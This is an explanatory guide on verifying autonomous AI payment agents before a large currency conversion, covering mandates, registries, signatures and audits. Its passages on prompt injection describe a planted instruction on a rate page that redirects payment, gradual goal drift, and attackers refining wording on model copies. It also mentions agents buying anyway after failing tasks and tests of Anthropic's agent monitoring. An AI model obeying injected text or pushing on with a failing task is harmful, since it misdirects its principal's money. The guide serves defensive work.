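# How to verify an autonomous AI agent before a high-stakes transaction

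## What has to be verified when an agent transacts

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions such as payments without a person approving each one. Agents now order goods, pay invoices, buy data and hire other agents. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and the counterparty is the agent or firm on the other side of a deal. The relying party is whoever must decide whether to trust an unfamiliar agent with money or authority. That decision depends more on the agent's power to act than on its intelligence. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) sets its scope on this basis, including a simple script with authority over a wallet but excluding a highly autonomous customer-service bot that cannot create obligations.

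Agents still spend small sums. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports, from New York Times figures, that agents placed $20 million of orders through the payment processor Stripe between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026. Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same shopping days in 2025, so agents account for roughly one dollar in two thousand. Agent orders are growing fast, though. *Agentic BFCM* (Forter, 2026), which uses data from Forter's own merchant network, puts them at 197 times the level of the previous peak season, with an average order of $218.

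Much of this shopping also requires a person's approval at the last step. Stripe says that with Muse, Meta's personal agent, the customer approves the total of every purchase in the chat. Verification gets much harder when the payment is large, no person approves it, and the two agents have never dealt with each other.

### A $40,000 currency conversion

Suppose a firm owes a supplier money in euros. Its treasury agent, the software that manages the firm's cash, holds $40,000 for the payment and finds an unknown currency agent with an attractive rate. According to its public profile, the currency agent runs a named language model that an outside auditor has examined. It requires the dollars up front and will choose where and when to convert them. No employee of the firm will review the deal before the money moves. The value at risk, meaning the most the relying party could lose through the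 transaction, is $40,000, provided the treasury agent hands over only the money and not access to the firm's account. That is about 180 times Forter's average agent order.

The firm could lose money in four ways. The first is theft, in which the operator of the currency agent takes the dollars and never sends the euros. The second is substitution, in which the operator advertises the audited model but runs a cheaper one and keeps the savings. The euros arrive, perhaps at a rate one percent worse, and the firm may never notice that it lost $400. Third, an outsider could manipulate the agent into sending the euros elsewhere, even if the operator is honest and runs the right model. The fourth is honest error, such as a misread decimal or an old account number, which could cost the firm anything from a few dollars to the whole sum.

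Honest error is a real risk. Visa (2026) gave 22 models from 12 laboratories 15 shopping tasks, such as finding a television for a customer who had not spelled out every requirement. The models passed 57.2 percent of the runs; the best passed 82.2 percent and the worst 28.9 percent. In *Visa 首創業界 「AI 智慧購物評測」*, 蘇 (2026) reports on the same benchmark that the five models with the highest cost per run passed 65 percent and the five cheapest 50 percent, which suggests how much performance might fall if a cheaper model were substituted. In 53 percent of the failed runs, the model decided to buy anyway. The currency agent's task of converting dollars is far better specified than choosing a television, so the failure rates probably do not carry over, but the tendency to go ahead when it would be better to stop may well do so.

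### Four questions

A check that guards against one of these losses can be useless against another, because the checks answer different questions:

1. Who answers for the agent?
2. What has its principal authorised it to do?
3. Does it run the software that its operator claims?
4. Will it behave well in this case?

Agents have no money, rights or liabilities, so a claim for damages must reach a person or a company (Birch 2026, *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*). The currency agent may present a credential, which is a signed statement about it by a third party that others can check. If the trail behind the credential ends at a shell company, Birch calls the result "a well-signed statement about nobody". The firm also has to ask who is liable for its own agent. Major US banks are changing their terms so that customers bear the full loss from an AI assistant's wrong transfer, according to The Korea Daily's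 *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Michelle (2026), in *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes*, writes only that customers could be responsible. In either case, the firm would be unwise to count on its bank to cover the loss.

Authority has to be verified separately from identity, because a bank may know whose account an agent is using without knowing what the customer agreed to. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that customers of large US banks have given their passwords to agents that the banks never vetted. The login is genuine, but it doesn't show the limits of the agent's authority. A mandate does, because it is a signed statement of what a principal has authorised an agent to do, for example to convert up to $40,000 into euros before Friday. Consumer products have begun to include limits of this kind. *Black Friday will put AI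 shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) describes OpenAI's Wallet, which lets agents pay within bounds that the customer sets. Authority is harder to verify when an agent depends on a model supplier, a data provider, a wallet operator and further agents. Gong argues that every economically consequential step has to stay inside the principal's mandate.

The question about software arises because an audit covers a model, while the firm's money goes to a process running on the operator's computer. An ordinary exchange of messages doesn't show that this process is running the audited model. The agent's behavior also depends on the operator's standing instructions (the prompt) and the tools the model can call, so the same audited model with a different prompt is for practical purposes a different agent.

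The relying party most wants to know whether the agent will behave well, and this is the hardest thing to establish. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes trust as an expectation that the other party is both competent and willing to do a particular task. A reputable company can run the model it advertises, within a clear mandate, and its agent can still misplace a decimal point. Having someone who can be held responsible for the agent makes up for some of this risk. If a solvent company in a reachable jurisdiction will refund the $40,000, the firm has much less reason to care which model that company ran.

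### Why agents are harder to judge than firms or ordinary software

A firm dealing in conventional finance must open accounts and pass identity and money-laundering checks. Gong notes that in finance built on public ledgers, software can control an address and trade from it without any such procedure. Because new identities are easy to create, an operator whose agent has cheated one customer can return under another name, or use a thousand names at once.

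Agents also change faster than firms do. A company's staff and habits shift over months, but an operator can replace an agent's model or rewrite its prompt between requests without changing its name or address. Last month's audit and last week's good service may therefore not apply to the current agent. Hu and Rong recommend treating a major update as the start of a new probation period, but this works only if the relying party learns of the update.

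One successful test is weak evidence that an agent will succeed again, even if nothing has changed. A conventional payment program normally does the same thing with the same input, so a test today is informative about tomorrow. Visa ran every task three times with each model. 蘇 reports that all three runs passed in only 33 percent of the pairings of model and task, and that the average pass rate was 56.6 percent. These figures imply that after one successful run, the chance that the other two also succeeded was about 58 percent.

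Prompt injection is the weakness most specific to language models. A model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no dependable barrier between them, so it may follow text in the material as an instruction. For example, an attacker could add a line to a web page of exchange rates telling any agent that reads it to send proceeds to a certain account. If the currency agent then fetched the page to compare prices, the model would read that line along with the operator's instructions and could change the payee. A message from the currency agent could also carry text meant to manipulate the firm's treasury agent. Hu and Rong add a slower variant, in which a counterparty nudges an agent over a long conversation until it drifts from its original goal. An excellent record offers little protection against either attack, because the attacker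 is using an agent that had behaved well until then.

Speed makes all of this worse because an agent can repeat a $400 mistake a hundred times before anyone notices, losing as much as in a single $40,000 theft. Speed also leaves little time for checking, since a counterparty that expects an answer in seconds will not wait for a lawyer or for a proof that takes an hour to compute.

### Hash, signature, blockchain and smart contract

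Most technical checks on agents rest on a few tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from data of any size. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces 256 bits from a two-word note or a model file of several hundred gigabytes. The same data always give the same hash, even the smallest change gives an unrecognisably different one, and a good formula makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same hash. An auditor can therefore publish the hash of the model it examined as a commitment, which means that nobody can later change the model file unnoticed. However, the hash does not show that the currency agent used that file to answer the firm.

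A digital signature depends on a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can then confirm that someone with the private key signed that exact message. The message may still be false, and the signer may be a thief who copied the key.

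A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep copies of. They add entries in batches called blocks, and each block contains the hash of the previous one. Changing an old entry would therefore invalidate all the later hashes, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. An account on such a ledger is little more than a key pair, which a program can generate almost instantly and for free. This is one reason new identities are so easy to create. Once a payment has entered the ledger, generally no bank can reverse it.

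A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. The firm could put its dollars into a contract that releases them only when tokens worth the agreed number of euros reach the firm's own address, which would make plain theft very difficult. But the contract works only with facts on the ledger. Somebody has to report outside facts, such as whether a bank transfer arrived or which model chose the rate, and the firm must trust whoever does.

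### Six bases of trust

Hu and Rong compared protocols agents use to deal with one another, including ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain. They grouped the reasons one agent might trust another into six categories.

| Basis | What the relying party goes by | In the currency example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | The profile that names the model | Nobody has checked it |
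| Brief | A credential | The auditor's signed report | It goes out of date, and the issuer may be careless |
| Proof | Cryptographic or hardware evidence of what ran | Evidence that the named model produced this trade | It is costly and covers only what the parties specified |
| Stake | Money that the agent deposits in advance and loses for misconduct | A deposit of some part of the $40,000 | Someone must detect the misconduct, usually after the loss |
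| Reputation | The record of earlier dealings | Ratings from past conversions | Ratings can be false, and a good record can precede one large theft |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Release of $2,000 at a time | Tight limits make the agent less useful |

The categories overlap somewhat. A signed mandate, for instance, counts in their scheme both as a brief and as a proof.

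Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis is enough. They argue from the design of the mechanisms and the known attacks on them, without measuring losses, but much of their case follows logically from how the mechanisms depend on one another. Nobody can fairly take a deposit without a finding of fault, which has to come from proofs, audits or repeated work. Stakes and reputations both lose force if a cheater can return under a new name, so they need credentials that tie an agent to someone. A proof that a certain model ran is of little use until somebody has judged that model fit for the job. The mixture Hu and Rong favour is more open to dispute. They would use proof and stake to gate high-impact actions, credentials to establish identity, reputation as an additional signal and hard constraints throughout, with requirements that rise over four tiers from T0 to T3. Yet they also list proofs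 as requiring heavy computation and depending on tasks that someone can specify precisely. Getting "the best rate available this afternoon" is much harder to specify than the arrival of euros.

Proof is the basis most easily mistaken for a guarantee of good conduct. Hu and Rong write that "proofs guarantee integrity, not alignment". A proof shows that the computation ran as specified, but not that the agent's aims are ones that the people relying on it would accept. Suppose the currency agent's operator secretly owns a trading venue and has instructed the audited model to prefer it, at a rate two percent below the market. The agent could supply a flawless proof that the named model, given its actual input, chose that venue, and the firm would still lose $800. The proof would be just as flawless if an attacker had planted a line in the input, because the model did process that line and produce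 that payment. An operator can also choose to prove only the steps that look good. A proof that covers the whole decision is still useful because it rules out the use of a cheaper model. To avoid the $800 loss, though, the firm would need to compare the rate with the market or pay through a smart contract that enforces a minimum rate.

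## Checking who is behind the agent and what it may do

Of the four questions, the cheapest to settle are who answers for the agent and what its principal has authorised. A computer verifies a signature in a fraction of a second, and most of the remaining work is looking things up. The firm should give this work to ordinary code that follows fixed rules, because a persuasive message might lead a language model to accept a bad signature. For the $40,000 conversion the procedure is as follows, and the firm should stop if any step fails:

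1. Get the currency agent's public key from somewhere other than the agent's own messages, such as a registry or its operator's website.
2. Send the agent a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
3. Verify with the public key that the agent has signed this number together with the firm's name.
4. Trace the key to a legal person. Find a credential in which a trusted issuer ties the key to a company, then look up the company in the official register.
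5. Read the mandate that lets the agent trade for that company. The company must have signed it, and it must name the agent's key.
6. Compare the deal with the mandate's limits on amount, currency and date.
7. Just before paying, check that the mandate and the credentials are still in date and that no issuer has revoked them.

The source of the key matters because an impostor can generate a key pair and answer any challenge with it. If the firm took the key from the impostor's message, the challenge would prove only that the impostor holds that key. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* presents a draft specification that ties an agent's key to an internet domain and shows whether the registration is current. But a domain is cheap and its owner may be hard to find, so the firm still has to identify the company behind it. McConvey (2026), in *Agents are going rogue, and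 it’s up to the identity sector*, names GLEIF, the foundation behind the global system of company identification codes, among the bodies working on verifiable trust for agents.

The challenge must be new each time, or an eavesdropper could record yesterday's answer and send it again. The signed reply should include the firm's name to prevent a relay, in which a fraudulent agent forwards the firm's challenge to the genuine currency agent and passes back the reply. The genuine agent would address its reply to the fraudster, so the firm would see the wrong name. The agent should also sign the payment instructions, since a correct answer to a challenge doesn't protect an account number sent a minute later.

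### Signed mandates in AP2

The currency agent will need similar evidence about the firm's treasury agent. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives that evidence a standard form. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards association (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). According to the Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group developing the payment specifications.

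AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers what the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment, including the one that supplies the card details or other means of payment. Each mandate can be open, setting limits for a deal not yet found, or closed, approving one particular deal.

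If the firm used AP2 with nobody present at the time of payment, the treasury agent would be the shopper and the currency agent the merchant:

1. The firm's treasurer reads the proposed limits on a screen that no language model controls and signs the open mandates. These contain the treasury agent's public key, so they are useless to a thief who copies them without the private key.
2. The currency agent's operator signs an offer of euros for dollars.
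3. The treasury agent signs closed mandates that contain the hash of this exact offer.
4. The merchant compares the offer with the open checkout mandate, and the payment provider compares the amount and payee with the open payment mandate. The merchant and its payment processor then return signed receipts.

Fixed-rule code must do the comparison, because AP2 treats any agent as a potential attacker. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a sample mandate for a $199 pair of sneakers lasts one hour and allows up to $200. The merchant or the payment provider can also refuse to proceed until a person approves the final deal, which seems a sensible default for a $40,000 transaction.

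These checks protect the firm less than they appear to. The merchant compares the offer with the checkout mandate, and here the merchant is the operator whom the firm has reason to doubt. The payment provider is independent, but the payment mandate contains only a hash of the offer, so the provider can't see from it how many euros the operator promised. AP2's predefined limits don't include a minimum exchange rate. AP2 allows new kinds of limit, but having the firm's own code check the rate before the treasury agent signs would be safer. If the market rate were 0.90 euros to the dollar, a floor of 35,640 euros would cap the loss from a poor rate at one percent. The floor wouldn't make the operator deliver the euros, though the signed offer would be useful evidence in a dispute.

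A hijacked agent might also use one mandate twice, turning a $40,000 limit into $80,000 of payments. AP2 forbids an agent to present further open mandates until it has a receipt rejecting the previous ones, but a hijacked agent could ignore this rule, so the payment provider should keep its own count of the payments made under each mandate.

The units of the payment limit also need to be tested. The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A limit of $40,000 is 4,000,000 cents, so a program that read this number as dollars would allow a payment of $4 million.

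AP2 also doesn't yet cover cases where a shopping agent passes its mandate to another agent. If the treasury agent used a second agent to find a rate, the firm would need a separate way to limit what the second agent could do.

### How the card networks recognise agents

AP2 does not itself establish who the agent is. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a vendor's guide, says Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol does this. The agent sends signed information about its identity in the headers of its web requests, the technical lines that precede the content. A shop can check the signature before dealing with the agent. American Banker's *Mastercard, Visa embrace agentic AI* describes the aim as telling trusted agents from rogue ones, and lists Adyen, Checkout.com and Coinbase among Visa's partners.

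Mastercard has its own programme, Agent Pay, and said in September 2025 that it would enable all its US cardholders by that year's holiday season. Ant International, whose Alipay+ network links more than 40 digital wallets, has built a third scheme. It gives each agent a trust rating and a "Know Your Agent" identity that certifies what the agent may do, according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Gets Its Own Payment Protocol*.

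On 10 September 2026, Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced a joint Know-Your-Agent framework, meant to let one network recognise an agent that another has already checked. The work is at an early stage. In their release, Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026), the companies say that they "have begun collaboration" and that each network will keep its own verification and decisions. The Next Web's *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on ID checks* reports that the framework would link each agent to a validated operator and that the work runs through a Singapore regulator's platform. Vaughn (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, and Mastercard Agree on Agent Identity Standard*, points out that the announcement included no specifications, governance or timeline.

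EMVCo, the card industry's technical standards body, is at a similar stage. It put a framework for agent payments out for public review until 30 September, and wrote only that it "may consider" Know-Your-Agent features for future publications. If the currency agent's profile listed a joint Know-Your-Agent certificate from the three companies, the firm should ask to see the specification behind it. A credential from one network's existing scheme would be more believable, and the firm could ask that network to confirm it.

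### ERC-8004

An agent outside the card networks may point to its entry under ERC-8004, the proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* defines three registries, each of them a smart contract:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number, in the form of a token that its owner can transfer, and a link to a file with the agent's description, contact points and, optionally, its wallet.
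- The reputation registry collects feedback from clients.
- The validation registry records checks of an agent's work. The agent's owner or operator sends a request to a chosen validator, which examines the inputs and outputs and publishes a score from 0 to 100.

The validator might re-run the work, verify a cryptographic proof or rely on trusted hardware. Since the agent's side chooses both the validator and the work, perfect scores could come from easy jobs or from a validator friendly to the agent's side. Any penalty for a dishonest validator has to be arranged outside the standard.

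To use an entry, the firm needs the agent's number, the blockchain and the registry's address. Anyone can deploy a lookalike registry and issue the same number, so the firm should compare the registry's address with a trusted list. Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry*, for example, gives the addresses for the Base blockchain. The firm should then send its challenge to the account that owns the entry.

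Even a genuine entry proves little about the agent. The standard states that it can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities are "functional and non-malicious". It doesn't require the file to name a company, and Gong notes that many entries are only placeholders. In a developer forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one participant objected that the agent's signature doesn't cover the language model behind it. Gong proposes an identity that binds together the operator, the software version, the wallet's authority and the permitted tasks, which is much closer to what the firm needs.

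The validation registry was still missing in mid-2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a June study, found no live deployment of it on the blockchains it covered. The official contracts repository added addresses for another network, 0G, on 11 June, but the list that 0G Labs (2026) published in July has only identity and reputation registries. Base likewise describes ERC-8004 as a protocol with two contracts. This evidence doesn't show whether a validation registry was deployed later in the year. If the currency agent offers a validation score, the firm should look for the registry's address in the official repository. If there is none, the firm should treat the score as the agent's own claim.

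### How the check fails

A thief who copies the currency agent's private key can answer the challenge. Agents' keys are exposed because software must use them at any hour without a person entering a password. The thief would probably ask the firm to send its dollars to a new account, so the firm should confirm the account by telephone, using a number from the company's official records. A call takes a few minutes, which is worthwhile for a $40,000 transaction.

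If the thief takes the treasury agent's key instead, the open mandates limit the damage to the approved payees, amount and hour. In one AP2 variant, the company that provides the agent signs mandates in place of the user, so a thief with the provider's key might be able to sign for many customers at once.

A transferable identity can mislead a firm even if nobody steals it. Suppose an operator completes 500 honest conversions and then sells its ERC-8004 token. The buyer gets the same agent number with all its good feedback, and the buyer's signature is valid. The ledger records the transfer, so the firm can check when the token last changed hands and ignore feedback from before that date. But an owner could instead sell the private key, which leaves no trace on the ledger. A credential that names the operator helps, because the named company would have to explain what happened to its key.

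Revocation can be too slow for agents. Suppose a thief copies a key at 10:00 and the operator reports it at 10:20. If the issuer updates its list of revoked credentials on the hour, the stolen key will still pass a check at 10:50. A one-hour mandate signed at 9:30 would have expired by then, even if nobody had noticed the theft. Short expiry is therefore safer than relying on revocation. The firm should also refuse to pay when it can't reach the revocation list, because a thief might be blocking access to it.

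The procedure doesn't detect a manipulated agent, because the currency agent's key, operator and mandate are still genuine after a prompt injection. A mandate with a list of approved payees can stop the firm's own agent from paying a stranger, but it doesn't control what the currency agent does once the dollars have arrived. The signed offer should therefore specify the account that will receive the euros. If the currency agent sends them elsewhere, the firm can show that the operator broke its promise, whatever the cause.

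### Signatures after the announcement of 5 December 2026

These checks assume that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name any algorithm in their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They say the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so the algorithms need to be changed, and patching one product won't be enough. They are withholding their methods and see no immediate threat to the public. They say the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards agency, are unaffected, and they plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

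Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent. US agencies have been less consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in a notice on 2 December. In a statement the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

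The public doesn't know whether the weaknesses affect any signature scheme. AP2's sample mandates use elliptic-curve signatures, as Bitcoin does, and The Rupture Brief notes that the joint statement doesn't say whether elliptic-curve mathematics is affected. The firm has no reason to reject such signatures today. For this week's conversion, a stolen key or a manipulated agent is much more likely to cause a loss than a forged signature.

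The firm should still not rely on signatures alone. If the credential, the mandate and the ledger account all use the same signature scheme, one method of forgery would defeat all three. Calling the operator or paying in small instalments would still offer some protection.

Signed records that must last for years are more exposed to new forgery methods than a challenge the agent answers in seconds. Suppose the firm sues over the conversion in 2029, after someone has published a way to forge the type of signature it used. The operator could then argue that the firm forged the signed offer and backdated it. To guard against this, the firm can lodge a hash of the signed documents with an independent timestamping service now. The timestamp would show that the documents existed before the forgery method did, provided that the hash function and the service's own records remain sound. For keys that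 stay in use for years, such as those of auditors and credential issuers, the firm should ask for a post-quantum signature alongside the current one.

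## Commissioning and reading a third-party audit

A genuine signature and a valid mandate don't show that the currency agent converts money correctly. The claim in its public profile that an outside auditor has examined the model offers some reassurance, but an audit of the model alone leaves out the prompt, tools and credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) locates most identity-related vulnerabilities in those three parts. The firm therefore needs to know what else the auditor examined, and whether the operator has changed any of it since.

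### What an auditor can examine

An audit of the whole currency agent would cover:

- the model
- the prompt, which might tell the agent to favour a particular trading venue
- the tools, such as rate feeds, trading venues and bank transfers
- the permissions, including the largest payment the agent can make
- the logs of past conversions
- the operator's controls, such as who can change the prompt and who can stop the agent

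How much of this the auditor sees depends on the access that the operator grants.

| Access | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The agent's replies and payments in response to test orders | How often the agent failed on those orders | Why it failed, and what would trigger other failures |
| Grey-box | Also the prompt, tools, settings and logs | Whether the prompt favours a venue, and whether ordinary code enforces the payment limits | Whether the model has a hidden flaw |
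| White-box | Also the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, and its internal computations | Which model file the auditor tested, with better evidence about hidden flaws | Whether the operator's staff follow their own rules |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data, internal test results | How the operator builds, changes and monitors the agent | How the agent handles new orders, unless the auditor also tests it |

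*Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sets out the black-box, white-box and outside-the-box levels of access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses a company that deploys somebody else's model as its standard example of grey-box access. The currency agent's operator may well be such a company. If so, it can't offer white-box access, and the auditor has to rely on the model developer's claims about what is inside the model. Other writers define grey-box access differently, so an audit report should list what the auditor saw instead of giving only a label.

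According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), black-box tests are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model). Query limits can also leave the auditor with too few results. Deeper access helps with both problems. For example, an auditor who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word can estimate how likely a rare failure is without waiting for it to happen.

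Even an auditor with deep access has to trust the operator to some extent. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI developers. An auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible and described the lowest as the peak of current practice. An operator that shows the auditor false logs might therefore go undetected.

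### From a claim to a test plan

For a single $40,000 conversion, the firm will almost always be reading an audit that the operator commissioned. A firm that planned to use the agent every day might commission its own. The steps are the same in both cases:

1. Fix the version. The auditor records hashes of the prompt, the tool code, the settings and, if possible, the model file. For a rented model, the auditor records the developer's exact version name and the test dates, because the developer could change what runs under that name.
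2. State a claim that a test could refute. "The agent is safe" won't do. A usable claim is that, for orders up to $40,000, the agent delivers euros to the account in the signed order within an hour, at a rate no more than one percent below the market.
3. Choose ordinary tests. The auditor draws orders at random from the kinds that customers place, including orders on days when the market moves sharply.
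4. Choose hostile tests. Testers plant instructions in exchange-rate pages, invoices and messages, and try to nudge the agent off course in long conversations.
5. Decide in advance what counts as a failure and how many tests to run, then report every result. An auditor who stops when the results look good will understate the failure rate.
6. State when the result expires, both by date and by the changes that would end it sooner.

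Three hundred real test conversions of $40,000 each would total $12 million, and a trading cost of only 0.1 percent would come to $12,000. To avoid this cost, auditors will want to use a simulated bank or $10 orders. Either is reasonable for finding misread decimals but unlikely to reveal theft, since a dishonest operator would handle the small orders perfectly and wait for a large one.

### What a clean set of tests proves

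Suppose the agent fails on a proportion *p* of ordinary orders. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If an agent passes all 300 tests in an audit, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such audits would come out clean. Lowering the bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. Clean tests can't establish whether the true rate is far below the bound, or zero.

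One failure in 300 tests raises the bound to about 1.6 percent, and two raise it to 2.1 percent. After one failure, the auditor would need about 470 tests in total to get back to 1 percent. If the operator changes the agent in the meantime, the count should restart from zero, because the earlier tests examined a different agent.

If every failure lost the whole $40,000, a 1 percent failure rate would cost an average of $400 per conversion and a 0.1 percent rate would cost $40. A regular customer making 250 conversions a year would have a 92 percent chance of at least one failure at the higher rate and a 22 percent chance at the lower one.

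The formula assumes independent tests, and auditors can easily break this assumption by repeating scenarios. If an auditor runs thirty scenarios ten times each, then in the worst case, where the agent always gives the same result on the same scenario, the 300 runs count as only thirty independent tests and the bound rises to 9.5 percent. In Visa's shopping benchmark, all three runs passed for 33 percent of the pairings of model and task, compared with about 18 percent expected if the runs were independent. Some tasks were easier for some models, so repeating a task gave less information than trying a new one.

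Audits can also mislead when the operator publishes only the favorable ones. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent will pass all 300 tests in an audit about 5 percent of the time. An operator that commissions twenty such audits has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one clean report, which it can publish alone. The firm should ask the operator for a signed statement that lists every audit of the agent.

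### When an attacker picks the input

Neither bound applies to attackers, because they don't pick inputs at random. Suppose one exchange-rate page in 10,000 has wording that makes the agent change the payee. The failure rate on random pages is then 0.01 percent, well below both bounds, and an auditor who tries 3,000 random pages has a 74 percent chance of missing the problem. An attacker can keep changing the wording until something works, testing each version on a copy of the same model or with one-dollar orders. If the attacker's attempts succeed as rarely as random pages do and cost a cent each, finding the page will take about $100 on average. The attacker can then use it against every customer, with a failure rate that may be close to 100 percent.

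Hostile tests are useful where more ordinary tests would add little. They measure how much effort an attack takes, so the audit report should state what the testers knew about the agent, which inputs they could alter, how long they worked, and whether they learned from each failed attempt. A week of attacks by a skilled tester who adapts provides better evidence than thousands of stock prompts. One successful attack refutes the claim that the agent resists attack, but if the testers find none, the firm learns only that they couldn't find one in the time they had.

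The auditor can give stronger assurance about rules that the model can't override. With grey-box access, the auditor can read the payment code and confirm that it rejects any account not named in the signed order, whatever the model writes. That finding would be more useful to the firm than several thousand test prompts that produced no failures.

### Certificates for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) publishes AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents. The company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million of investment, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. According to Fini, a software vendor, the older schemes SOC 2 (for security controls) and ISO 42001 (for AI management) assess the organisation that builds an agent, whereas AIUC-1 certifies the agent as a product.

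The audit combines an inspection with adversarial testing. According to Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation, an accredited auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it gets a certificate. BSI, the British standards body, inspects operational controls, including policies and processes. One requirement is to keep logs that would help someone investigate an incident. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* estimates that a company with AI governance already in place may need five to ten weeks to get certified. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says the red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, takes place every quarter. The Alliance lets certified companies show an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, where the firm could look up the currency agent's operator.

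The operator chooses the auditor and normally pays for the audit. AIUC accredits the auditors itself, without an outside body. The operator also decides which agent to submit and with which tools, so it could have the agent that quotes exchange rates certified and leave out the one that sends the money. Since most of these descriptions come from companies that sell audits or related products, the firm should ask for the report behind the certificate and check how many hostile prompts succeeded.

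Some "verification" schemes don't test the agent's behavior. *ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), an Ethereum standard for verifying agents registered under ERC-8004, covers the agent's smart contract, contract code, image, website and wallet. Each check that applies produces a risk score from 0 (best) to 100, and the overall score is the mean. Suppose the currency agent scores 0 on four checks but 100 on its wallet, because a threat database links the wallet to thefts. Its overall score is 20, which the standard classes as "Low Risk". Only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed results, so the firm would have to ask for the five separate scores.

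### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders now get their deepest access at the companies that develop the models. They examine the developers' own safety practices, so the firm can't learn from their work whether a particular currency agent works, but it can learn what terms an auditor can obtain from a powerful client.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) traces embedded assessment to March 2026, when one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A second assessment that summer, at OpenAI, lasted six days. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved in the incident they were investigating, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were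 often unreliable.

Anthropic now offers broader access than OpenAI. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The team has six members and works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations, each with a defined task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks with a handful of models and can read their raw reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not comparable to employee-like access. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI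 decides whether to grant it.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September.

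Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

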